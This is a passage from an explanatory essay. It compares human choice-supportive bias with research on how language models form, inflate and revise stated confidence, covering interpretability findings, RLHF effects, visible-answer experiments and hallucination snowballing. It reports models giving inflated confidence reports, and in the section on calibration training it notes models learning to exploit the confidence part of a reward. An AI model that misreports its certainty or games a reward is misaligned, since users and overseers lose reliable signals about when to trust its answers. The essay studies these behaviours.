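Jazayeri and Movshon don't think the choice causes the error. They propose that the brain tells two similar directions apart by giving most weight to neurons that respond best to directions somewhat to either side of the boundary. Using the same weights to estimate the direction would push the estimate away from the boundary. To test this, they asked observers whether the dots were moving towards the marker or in roughly the opposite direction, a much easier distinction that should call for different weights. The estimates no longer shifted away from the marker and, if anything, shifted towards it.

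That test used only two observers, and the main experiment used six, though each of the six completed about 8,000 trials. None of them reported their confidence, so the experiment shows that their estimates agreed too closely with an earlier choice but doesn't show that stated confidence rose.

### Resisting an argument

People often change an answer when someone challenges it. In a 2011 experiment by Valentine and Maras, a trainee barrister cross-examined people about a filmed crime they had seen four weeks earlier and tried to get them to change four of their answers. Seventy-three percent of the witnesses changed at least one.

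People who resist a challenge to their views can become more certain of them. In 2002 the psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty reported several experiments in which people resisted a message that attacked one of their attitudes. Their certainty rose only if they believed that the attack was strong and noticed that they had resisted it. If they thought the attack was weak, their certainty stayed the same. In later experiments, Tormala and Petty found that certainty rose when the message came from an expert but not when it came from someone with little expertise. It rose mainly among people who had thought carefully about the message.

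These conditions make some sense if people treat their own resistance as evidence. Suppose someone is 70% sure of a claim and hears a strong argument against it. She thinks the argument would persuade her 20% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. If she isn't persuaded, her confidence should rise to

(0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.82

If she is persuaded, her confidence should fall to about 44%. She has a 68% chance of resisting and a 32% chance of giving way, so her average confidence across the two outcomes is still 70%, as the rule for rational belief requires. A weak argument would not persuade her either way, so resisting it should leave her confidence at 70%.

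The calculation holds only if false beliefs are harder to defend than true ones. Someone who can find a reply to almost any argument learns very little from finding another. People may also overestimate how strong an argument was and become too confident after resisting it.

Unlike the people in this research, a witness who hears "you picked the wrong man" gets no argument to rebut, which may be one reason disconfirming feedback didn't significantly raise certainty in the eyewitness experiments. Attitudes are also often matters of value, so becoming surer of one is different from becoming surer of a factual mistake. Tormala and Petty also ran the later experiments, which therefore extend the original result but don't independently replicate it.

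### Arguing harder while less sure

Doubt can also lead people to defend a belief more energetically. Festinger had described a religious group whose members tried harder to convert others after events contradicted their beliefs. Gal and Rucker (2010) tested this idea in three experiments in *When in Doubt, Shout!*. They shook some people's confidence in an important belief. Those people then put more effort into advocating the belief, or said they intended to advocate it more, than people whose confidence had not been shaken.

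In one experiment described by Christianity Today, students wrote down their views on animal testing. Half used their weaker hand, because earlier studies had found that people feel less confident in what they write that way. All the students then used their preferred hand to write something persuasive, and those who had started with the weaker hand wrote significantly more words. The other experiments concerned vegetarianism and Mac computers. The effect was stronger when the belief mattered more to the person and weaker when people had a chance to affirm their beliefs.

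Tormala and Petty found that people's certainty could rise after a challenge. When Gal and Rucker lowered people's confidence, they advocated their beliefs more. These results are compatible because the amount someone writes in defence of a belief doesn't measure how certain they are of it. Rees (2010), in *When in doubt preach*, quotes Gal and Rucker's warning that an enthusiastic advocate may be "boiling over with doubt".

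The evidence for this comes from one pair of researchers, and the weaker-hand method allows another explanation. Writing with the weaker hand is slow and awkward, so these students may have left out some of what they wanted to say and made up for it in the second text. They would then have written more even if their confidence had never changed.

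## What a model's stated confidence reports

Eyewitnesses seem to work out how certain they were only when someone asks. A language model might do the same, going back over the question and its answer when the user requests a confidence rating. Or it might assess the answer as soon as it has written it, and use that assessment if asked later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose internal workings researchers can inspect and alter.

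### How the model produces the number

A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In the experiment, the text contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, and then instructions to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The activations at the line break can therefore depend on the answer but not on the instructions, so any confidence signal there must have formed before the model processed the request for a rating.

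The researchers found such a signal. They averaged the line-break activations for answers the model had rated high and subtracted the average for answers it had rated low. Adding this difference at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. A similar intervention at the last token before the rating also changed the rating, but only in later layers, around 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break, it had no effect. We would expect this order if the signal forms at the line break and the model reads it out later.

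The line break might instead hold the content of the answer, which would also affect the rating. To check, the researchers copied the line-break activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The high rating fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised the low rating. Copying between questions with similar ratings had less effect.

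They also replaced the model's record of the answer with averages from other questions, and its confidence ratings fell to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in a single layer, recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. Because most of the confidence did not return, the line break is probably not the only route by which the answer affects the rating.

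Finally, the researchers blocked attention from the last token before the rating to certain earlier tokens. With a very short rating prompt, blocking attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking attention to the line break changed about 21%. With the original, longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, probably because the signal also travelled through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between.

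Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The line-break activations explained a further 38%. Altering the activations just before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, didn't change the stated confidence.

The main pattern held with a 0–100 scale, on two other sets of questions and in another model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It mostly held in Magistral Small, which reasons at length before answering. In that model, erasing the signal at the line break made no difference, apparently because the reasoning text carried the same information.

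Activations can't depend on later text, so nothing the user says afterwards can change the signal that formed when the model first wrote "Almaty". If the rating rises from 70% to 90% on the next turn, the increase must come from the later text, a different reading of the old signal, or randomness in the reply. Kumaran and colleagues studied single ratings, so their results don't separate these possibilities.

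### Confidence as readiness to give the answer

A signal that forms after the answer could be an estimate of whether the answer is right, or it could be closer to the model's readiness to stand by it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two. "Commitment" in that title means a later decision to give the answer to a user, not having already stated it.

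Each model answered a question and then, in a separate prompt, rated its confidence. A third prompt repeated the question and the model's answer. The model then chose whether to give that answer to a fictitious user or abstain by saying "I don't know". The rating prompt didn't mention this choice, and the third prompt didn't include the rating.

The experiment tested eight models, counting Qwen 3 235B twice because it ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The others included GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash. The questions ranged from multiple-choice trivia to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that require written answers.

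In every combination of model and question set, the models abstained more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right. On the trivia questions, GPT-4o abstained on 85% of those it got wrong and 65% of those it got right. For Gemma 4, the figures were only 17% and 14%.

Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for stated confidence. One measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well it separated answers the model gave from those it withheld. The second was higher by 0.16 on average. Token-probability confidence was about as good at predicting whether the model gave an answer as whether the answer was right.

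The standard prompt included the warning "better to be safe than sorry", which might have made the models' choices unusual. A neutral prompt without the warning cut GPT-4o's abstentions on trivia from 72% to 35%, but the gap for stated confidence remained.

### Could an honest estimate produce the same gap?

The gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence reflects anything besides an estimate of correctness. A model that reports that estimate unaltered and withholds answers rated below some threshold would also produce a gap.

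Suppose a perfectly calibrated model rates 50 answers at 80% and another 50 at 40%. It gives the answers it rated at 80% and withholds the rest, so its ratings predict its decisions with an AUROC of 1. But calibration implies that 10 of the answers rated at 80% are wrong and 20 of those rated at 40% are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only about 0.71. This gap of 0.29 is larger than the one Kumaran found, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

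Kumaran's reply uses token-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence about the answer. In the models that answered without reasoning, it generally predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. For each model and question set, Kumaran fitted a line predicting stated confidence from token-probability confidence, and kept only the difference between each rating and the line's prediction.

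The part of stated confidence that remained after removing token-probability confidence predicted whether the model would give the answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was right (median 0.49). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, this remainder should be random error and predict nothing. The reverse procedure, which removed stated confidence from token-probability confidence, left a remainder that predicted both the decision (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

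This is good evidence that part of stated confidence influences or accompanies the decision but has little to do with the truth. It is weaker evidence that this part is a readiness to give the answer rather than a mistaken estimate that the model uses twice. For example, a model might overrate Almaty because texts about Kazakhstan mention the city so often. It would then give Almaty a high rating and choose it as the answer. This mistake would link the rating to the decision without helping to predict correctness, so the remainder would look the same as it did in the experiment.

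Kumaran claims only that the ratings follow the model's later behaviour more closely than they follow the truth, and doesn't deny that they are confidence. Whether or not the ratings count as confidence, a high number is a better sign that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right.

The reply is also weaker for models that reason before answering. Such a model's reasoning has often settled the answer before the model writes it, so the token probabilities reflect little of its earlier doubt. In four of the seven available comparisons, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token-probability confidence did. For these models, removing token-probability confidence therefore removes less of the evidence about the answer.

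### Looking for the decision inside the model

Kumaran also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer and before any mention of abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later give the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. Another predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only 0.66. Gemma 3 gave similar results, at 0.95 and 0.64.

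Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the model makes the later decision from the same question and answer, whereas correctness depends on facts that the model may not have. More interestingly, the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activation, and the answers formed two clusters along the decision probe's scale. The smaller cluster contained about 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma 4 later abstained. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, a probe could predict the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68.

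To test whether stated confidence affects the decision to abstain, Kumaran found the direction in Gemma 4's activations that separated high from low stated confidence, then removed the part it shared with token-probability confidence. Pushing the activations towards low confidence while the model was deciding made it abstain more often. Pushing them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. Pushing them along a direction specific to token-probability confidence also changed the decision, so stated confidence isn't the only influence on it. Kumaran ran this test only on Gemma 4 because the two directions were too similar to separate in Gemma 3.

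The models rated their confidence only after they had answered, so these results don't show that answering made them more confident. The improvement from 0.68 to 0.94 means that decisions, including decisions to abstain, became easier to predict, not that confidence rose. A model's readiness to stand by an answer could raise its confidence after it states the answer, but showing this would require comparing those ratings with ones it gives when it can't see its earlier answer. The next section covers that comparison.

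### What a model can tell about its own mistakes

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found, in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, that a model keeps some track of its errors after answering, which we might not expect if it became ready to defend whatever it had just written. They had Gemma 3 answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and had it answer the question again.

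The model's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. When it checked them, it judged 98% of the right answers correct, but also 68% of the wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had judged incorrect and 27% of the wrong answers it had judged correct. About a third of these changes produced a right answer, and overall accuracy rose to 79.2%.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much confidence should change after a self-check. Out of 1,000 answers, about 755 are right and 245 wrong. The model endorses about 740 of the right ones and 167 of the wrong ones, so an endorsed answer has an 82% chance of being right. A flagged answer has about a 16% chance. Someone who knew only the model's overall accuracy could justifiably raise their confidence in an answer from about 76% to 82% after the model endorsed it.

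The later check may not justify even that increase in the model's own confidence. The check and the model's first rating appear to draw on the same signal, which forms just after the answer. If the first rating already reflected that signal, treating the check as new evidence would count the signal twice.

Among the wrong answers, token-probability confidence predicted which mistakes the model would catch no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. Stated confidence reached 0.74, and a probe on the activations at the line break reached 0.89. The model's rating therefore reflected some of its doubt about wrong answers, though less than the probe detected. The model endorsed 68% of its mistakes and gave them higher ratings on average than the ones it flagged.

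The signal at the line break also seems to influence the check. When the researchers erased the model's record of its answer, the model could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the line-break activations recovered about 74% of that ability. Erasing the line-break signal alone did not reduce this ability, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information.

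A probe could also partly predict which wrong answers the model would correct, with an AUROC of only 0.61 for Gemma 3 but 0.77 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In Gemma 3, neither the ratings nor the token probabilities predicted this at all.

### Components that push the number up

A model's stated confidence doesn't always reflect its internal doubt. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, that inflate their confidence ratings. When a model had answered a question wrongly, they replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one and left everything else the same. They measured how strongly the model favored a high rating (70 to 99) over a low one (0 to 30).

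To find the components responsible for the preference for high numbers, the researchers kept the cases in which the true answer sharply reduced that preference. A small set of components in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, cutting 3,000 of roughly 528,000 internal connections removed 75% to 79% of the preference.

Damping ten of these components made the ratings much better calibrated. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. The lower ECE doesn't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a model could reach a low ECE by giving every answer the same rating, equal to its overall accuracy. A standard formula for rescaling the finished ratings did at least as well for Llama, with an ECE of 0.008. The damping experiment is more useful as evidence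 that these components help produce the high ratings.

One might expect that the true answer lowered confidence because the model recognised it as the true answer and lost faith in its own. A further test on Qwen2.5-3B makes this unlikely. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", the model had answered "architect". The researchers tried four kinds of replacement across the set of questions:

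| Replacement answer | Example | Average change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Another wording of the true answer | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Every replacement, even "board game", lowered the preference by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is "confident in what it said, not in what is true".

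That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because the researchers selected cases in which the model's own answer got a much higher rating than the true one. In other cases, the true answer raised confidence through a different set of components.

Kim and Kang give a better idea of the average effect. Across all the questions a model got wrong, its stated confidence in its own wrong answer was only 0.044 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than in another model's wrong answer to the same question, and about the same as in the correct answer. Stated confidence was also poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones in general, averaging only 0.056 higher for correct answers than for another model's wrong ones. A model's preference for its own mistakes therefore seems to be real but usually small. The preference could also arise even if the model doesn't favour an answer for being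 its own, since its mistakes are the wrong answers it already treated as most plausible.

### Training as a cause

Training is one likely source of inflated ratings. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to be useful in conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that token probabilities are generally well calibrated before this stage and become less so during it.

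A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict which reply people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives confident replies higher scores, the language model will learn to produce them.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias. They attached random confidence scores to existing replies, so a reward model sometimes saw the same reply with both a high score (7 to 10) and a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rated the high-scored version higher, even for replies that people had rejected. The researchers also compared two language models before and after this kind of training. The models' confidence ratings varied widely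 beforehand, and most were near the top of the scale afterwards.

The comparison doesn't prove that the reward caused the change, but a second experiment gives stronger evidence. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence scores on good replies and low ones on bad replies. On school mathematics problems, a version of Llama 3 8B trained with this reward model had an ECE 6.44 percentage points lower than one trained in the usual way, and it was slightly more accurate.

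Reward models also influence wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. It would tend to score "Almaty is the capital" above both "I'm certain it's Almaty" and "I think it's Almaty". The human preferences used to train such models also went against hedging, but did not particularly favor words of certainty. This could better explain why a model drops "probably" than why it raises a number from 70% to 90%.

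Findings on how RLHF affects stated confidence are mixed. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, cites a 2023 finding that RLHF made token probabilities less well calibrated but stated numbers better calibrated. It also cites later work that found a bias towards certainty. Such a bias explains why a model's first rating is too high more directly than why its second would be higher still, since a rating that starts at 95% has little room to rise.

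Models that reason at length often learn from a simpler reward, which depends only on whether the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem is correct. This reward doesn't train a model to report doubt, because a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model states 60% or 99% confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained this way as systematically overconfident and concludes that developers have to train for calibration separately.

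Doing so has proved difficult. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that average confidence after reinforcement learning was only 9.7% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, although the success rate was 39.1% lower. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that some rewards push models towards overconfidence and others towards underconfidence. With badly designed rewards, models learned to exploit the confidence part of the reward and became less accurate, mostly on harder questions.

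Calibration training can improve a model's stated confidence without teaching it much new about its own errors. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that such training mainly changed the late layers, where the model turns an existing internal signal into a stated number. Before the training, nearly all the model's errors came with high confidence. Afterwards, the stated number followed the signal more closely, and the model's reasoning was no less accurate.

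## What happens when a model can see its own earlier answer

To test whether stating an answer makes people more confident in it, a psychologist would ideally compare a person who remembers her answer with the same person without that one memory. Nobody can run this experiment, so the racetrack studies had to compare different people before and after a bet. Asking the same person twice doesn't help, because she remembers her first answer.

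A language model's only record of its earlier answer is its context, so researchers can save the answer and the model's confidence, delete the answer from the context, and ask again. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues used this method in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). A journal version, *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, but the figures below come from the July 2025 preprint.

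### The two-turn experiment

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, a smaller version of the Google model described in the previous section. Each question named a city and offered two latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong latitude was always about 50% above or below the right one, so the right answer here must be 16.8. The model got about three-quarters of the questions right.

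In the second turn, the model read the question again, along with its first reply. One version showed the reply in full, for example "My answer is b". The other replaced the letter with "xx" and told the model about the replacement. Both versions then described another language model, trained on the same data, and gave its accuracy, between 50% and 100%. This adviser's answer agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced with "xx", leaving the model with no advice. The model then gave its final answer.

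The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could choose its answers and accuracy. They combined two ways of displaying the first answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy to make 36 versions of the experiment, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

The researchers measured token-probability confidence instead of asking the model how sure it was. They compared the probabilities of "a" and "b" as the next token after "My answer is:". Gemma's raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided the scores behind them by 3.3, a value they had fitted on 40,000 other questions. This correction turns a raw probability of 97% into about 75%. With the correction, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09.

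The researchers measured confidence in the first answer throughout, even when the model finally chose the other one, so a rise in the average can't come from counting only the cases where the model kept its first answer.

### What seeing the answer changed

The comparison without advice is the simplest, because neither version gave the model any new information about the city. Gemma's average confidence in its first answer rose by 0.210 between the turns when it could see that answer, and changed by 0.001 when it couldn't.

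Kumaran and colleagues report these figures as overconfidence, meaning the average gap between the model's final confidence and that of an ideal reasoner who starts from the same first estimate. Without advice, the ideal reasoner learns nothing new and keeps its first estimate, so the gap equals the average change in the model's confidence. The 0.001 therefore means that the model's confidence barely changed on average. It doesn't show whether that confidence matched the model's accuracy.

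The model also kept its answer more often when the answer was visible. Across all kinds of advice, it changed 13.1% of visible answers and 32.5% of hidden ones. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer but changed roughly 12% of hidden ones, judging from the averages.

Those changes without advice happen mostly by chance. The software picked each answer at random according to the model's probabilities, so a model that gives b a 75% chance will sometimes answer a. When the model could see its first answer, that answer's probability rose so high that the software never picked the other one.

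This randomness also makes the visible answer poor evidence. If the model gives b a 75% chance and the software happens to pick b, we learn nothing from the pick about where Ban Pa Sak is, and the model could work out the same probabilities again from the question. A different prompt may lead it to a slightly different estimate, so the first answer might deserve a little weight as a second opinion, but that seems too little to justify an average rise of 21 points.

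### Copying, context and ownership

Language models often repeat text from their context, so Gemma might have copied the letter from its first reply without considering the question again. To test this, the researchers had it pick the even number from a pair of two-digit numbers, a task it could do perfectly. In one condition, they replaced its answer in the conversation with the wrong number. A model that only copied would keep the planted answer as often as its own. Gemma changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers and only 8.8% of its own correct ones.

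This rules out blind copying on an easy task. It is weaker evidence about latitudes, where the model may have no clear knowledge to check the answer against. Gemma also kept a quarter of the planted errors, but these rates average over every kind of advice, which may explain some of the errors it kept.

Another possibility is that models give more weight to anything in their context than to facts they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence and the earlier answer were both in context. Gemma changed 17.2% of its answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden. Most of the original effect remained, although the researchers describe the change in its size inconsistently. They report in the main text that the difference was not significant, but in a figure caption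 they call the new effect significantly smaller.

The effect of showing the answer disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of the answers it could see and 31.3% of those it couldn't, a difference that wasn't significant. Seeing an answer therefore isn't enough to make the model keep it.

However, the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt had no such remark about Gemma's own accuracy. The new wording may therefore have cast doubt on the answer as well as attributing it to another model. The paper also reports this test's results only for changes of answer, not for confidence.

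Kumaran and colleagues call the effect a choice-supportive bias and offer two explanations, similar to those for bettors. The model may be driven to stay consistent with what it has said, or it may treat its visible answer as a substitute for the evidence that produced it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them. A simpler possible explanation is that models learn from text in which speakers rarely contradict themselves a line later, so they predict that a speaker who has said b will say b again.

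### How far advice should move a model

Bayes' rule gives the ideal response to the adviser. Suppose the model gives b a 75% chance of being right, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. If b is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If a is right, the adviser has answered correctly, which happens 70% of the time. Confidence in b should therefore become

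(0.75 × 0.30) ÷ (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.225 ÷ 0.400 = 0.5625

An ideal reasoner would be much less sure of b but would still choose it. If the adviser had said b, confidence should have risen to 0.525 ÷ 0.600, or 0.875.

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the ideal reasoner's after opposing advice, but only about 1.1 times as far after agreeing advice. These ratios are averages over many questions, so applying them to the example only gives a sense of scale. Opposing advice would lower confidence from 75% to about 27%, and agreeing advice would raise it to about 89%. The model should expect this adviser to disagree 40% of the time, so its confidence after hearing the advice would average about 64%, whereas a rational reasoner's would average 75%, the same as before the advice.

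An ideal reasoner should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far more readily. When its first answer was hidden and a 70% accurate adviser disagreed, the model changed its mind more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 0.96. The threshold was 0.92 for a 60% accurate adviser. It was still 0.77 for a 50% accurate adviser, whose advice should have had no effect because, as the model was told in the prompt, 50% was no better than chance.

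The ideal calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. That is doubtful for two models trained on the same data, and shared mistakes make advice less informative. For example, if the model is right 75% of the time, an adviser might answer correctly on 80% of the questions the model gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. The adviser would still be 70% accurate overall, but its opposition should lower the model's confidence only from 75% to 60%, and its agreement should raise it only to 80%. By this standard, Gemma overreacted to opposition by even more than the reported ratio, and it also overreacted to agreement.

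Gemma overreacted to disagreement more than to agreement, whereas eyewitnesses usually do the opposite. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have taught models to defer to other people's views. But a model that simply deferred would also overreact to agreement, and Gemma did so only slightly.

### When the two biases meet

A visible first answer raises a model's confidence in that answer, and opposing advice lowers it too much, so the two errors partly cancel when they occur together. The table shows how far each model's average final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal reasoner's.

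| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| None | Visible | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Agreeing | Hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Agreeing | Visible | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Opposing | Visible | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

Gemma 3 27B's confidence after opposing advice was almost exactly right, but only because two large errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. A researcher who tested the model only while its earlier answer was visible might have concluded that it weighs criticism well.

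For Gemma 3 12B, Kumaran and colleagues estimate the overall effect of seeing the earlier answer at 0.21, an average of effects that varied widely with the advice the model received. The figure with the answer visible exceeded the figure with it hidden by about 0.04 when the advice agreed with the answer, 0.21 when there was no advice, and 0.39 when the advice opposed it. The effect was small with agreeing advice partly because confidence was already above 0.9 in most of those cases and had almost no room to rise.

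The table also shows that, without advice, GPT-4o's final confidence was 0.29 higher when it could see its earlier answer than when it couldn't. Only 0.14 of this difference was a rise in confidence since the first turn. The other 0.15 was a drop when the answer was hidden, perhaps because the model's earlier reply then read "My answer is xx", which is unusual wording for a reply.

GPT-4o also usually changed its answer when advice opposed it, whether the answer was visible (83.8%) or hidden (87.9%). Without advice, it changed 0.7% of visible answers and 35.2% of hidden ones. Across all kinds of advice, o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, changed 18.1% of visible answers and 42.6% of hidden ones, but OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities needed to measure its confidence. A small DeepSeek model changed its answers more often after agreement than after opposition,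 so the researchers concluded that it couldn't follow the advice and did not analyse it further.

### Whether wrong answers gain too

The paper and its supplement don't report right and wrong answers separately, so the average rise of 0.21, or 21 points, combines the two. Some of it very probably came from the wrong answers, because confidence in the right ones likely started too high to account for all of it. Suppose the right answers, which were three-quarters of the total, started at an average confidence of 80%. They could rise by at most 20 points, which would add at most 15 points to the overall average. The wrong answers would have to supply at least the other 6, by rising about 24 points on average. The 80% is an assumption, but the right answers would have had to start at 72% or below to account for the whole rise.

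Results were similar on a second set of questions, a four-option version of SimpleQA, which is a collection of difficult factual questions. Gemma 3 12B got only 40.5% right, so most of its first answers were wrong. In a statistical model that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to these results, seeing the first answer multiplied the odds in that answer's favour by about four, which would raise a probability of 50% to 80%. The statistical model also closely predicted Gemma's confidence on multiple-choice mathematics problems.

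All these results concern token probabilities for lettered options, and the abstention experiment by Kumaran showed that stated confidence can behave differently.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested stated confidence directly in six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, sometimes in the model's own reply and sometimes in the user's message. They then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct.

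Models assigned higher confidence to the same answer when it appeared as their own. The average increase was 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for a stated percentage and 0.27 for a verbal rating from "very low" to "very high". The increase varied widely between models. For the stated percentage, it was 0.35 for Qwen3 30B but only 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 showed increases of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22 on the three measures.

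Because the experiment covered all four options, three-quarters of these answers were wrong. If only the right ones had gained, each would have needed to gain about 72 percentage points to produce the average gain of 18 points in the models' stated percentages. The gap was largest for some wrong answers, which models rated near zero when presented as the user's but as high as 60% when presented as their own. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one can be right. Depending on the measure, the total averaged 135% to 243% when the answers were presented as the user's and 198% to 315% when they were presented as the model's own.

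This is the closest evidence that commitment raises stated confidence in wrong answers, but it compares confidence in an answer attributed to the model with confidence in the same answer attributed to another source. It doesn't track how confidence changes during a conversation. The models had not chosen most of the answers presented as theirs, and the prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. The effect also appeared without a list of options. Stated confidence was higher for the model's own answers on school mathematics problems (by 0.10), questions that invite common misconceptions (0.08) and MMLU questions without options (0.17).

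These results can be consistent with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that putting a different answer in the model's reply lowered its confidence. The model's confidence in any answer may rise when that answer appears in its reply, while its confidence in the answer it chose starts out higher than in the alternatives.

### What counts as the model's own

The bias also appears outside factual questions. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models on tasks adapted from research on human choices and found that models can describe and evaluate options in ways that favour the one they chose first.

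Telling a model that it wrote an opposing argument can also lead it to abandon the answer it has just given. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers. In a new conversation, each model answered the question correctly and then read its argument for a wrong option. In half the tests, the researchers told the model in a note that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session.

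The note made every model flip more often, raising the average rate from 48.7% to 55.7%. The rate rose from 23.4% to 30.4% for GPT-5.1, but only from 23.0% to 24.0% for Gemma 4 26B. The study measured flips, so it doesn't show what happened to confidence. But a tendency to repeat the latest answer can't explain the result, because models moved away from that answer more often with the note. The result fits better with the idea that models treat work as more reliable when they identify it as their own.

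An earlier answer can also affect replies to other questions, and a general drive for consistency does not easily explain these effects. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gave 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong planted "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply to the first question and measured how this changed the model's answer to the second.

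In 15 of the 19 models trained for conversation, planting a "Yes" to the first question made a "Yes" to the second less likely for more than half of the question pairs. Some of these shifts may be logically consistent, since a person who calls chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the planted word seems to change a model's activations in a similar way whatever the topic. When Armstrong removed one shared pattern from the activations, at most 17% of the influence on the second answer remained, whereas removing a random pattern left most or all of it.

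How a model uses an earlier answer can depend on its instructions. Armstrong gave one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, pairs of questions with the first answer already planted. When the instructions told the model to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in 12% of the pairs. When they described the model as a helpful assistant, the figure was 81% for the same questions and planted answers.

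## How one false statement leads to more within a single reply

A model's answer can affect the rest of the same reply, because the model generates each word based on the words before it. In 2023 GPT-4 told a user that 9677 was not a prime number and explained that it was 13 × 745. In fact 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When researchers asked GPT-4 in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it said no.

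In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues called this snowballing, meaning that an early false statement leads a model to make more false statements consistent with it. They thought GPT-4 gave the false factors because it had already written "No", not because it couldn't do the arithmetic.

### The 2023 experiments

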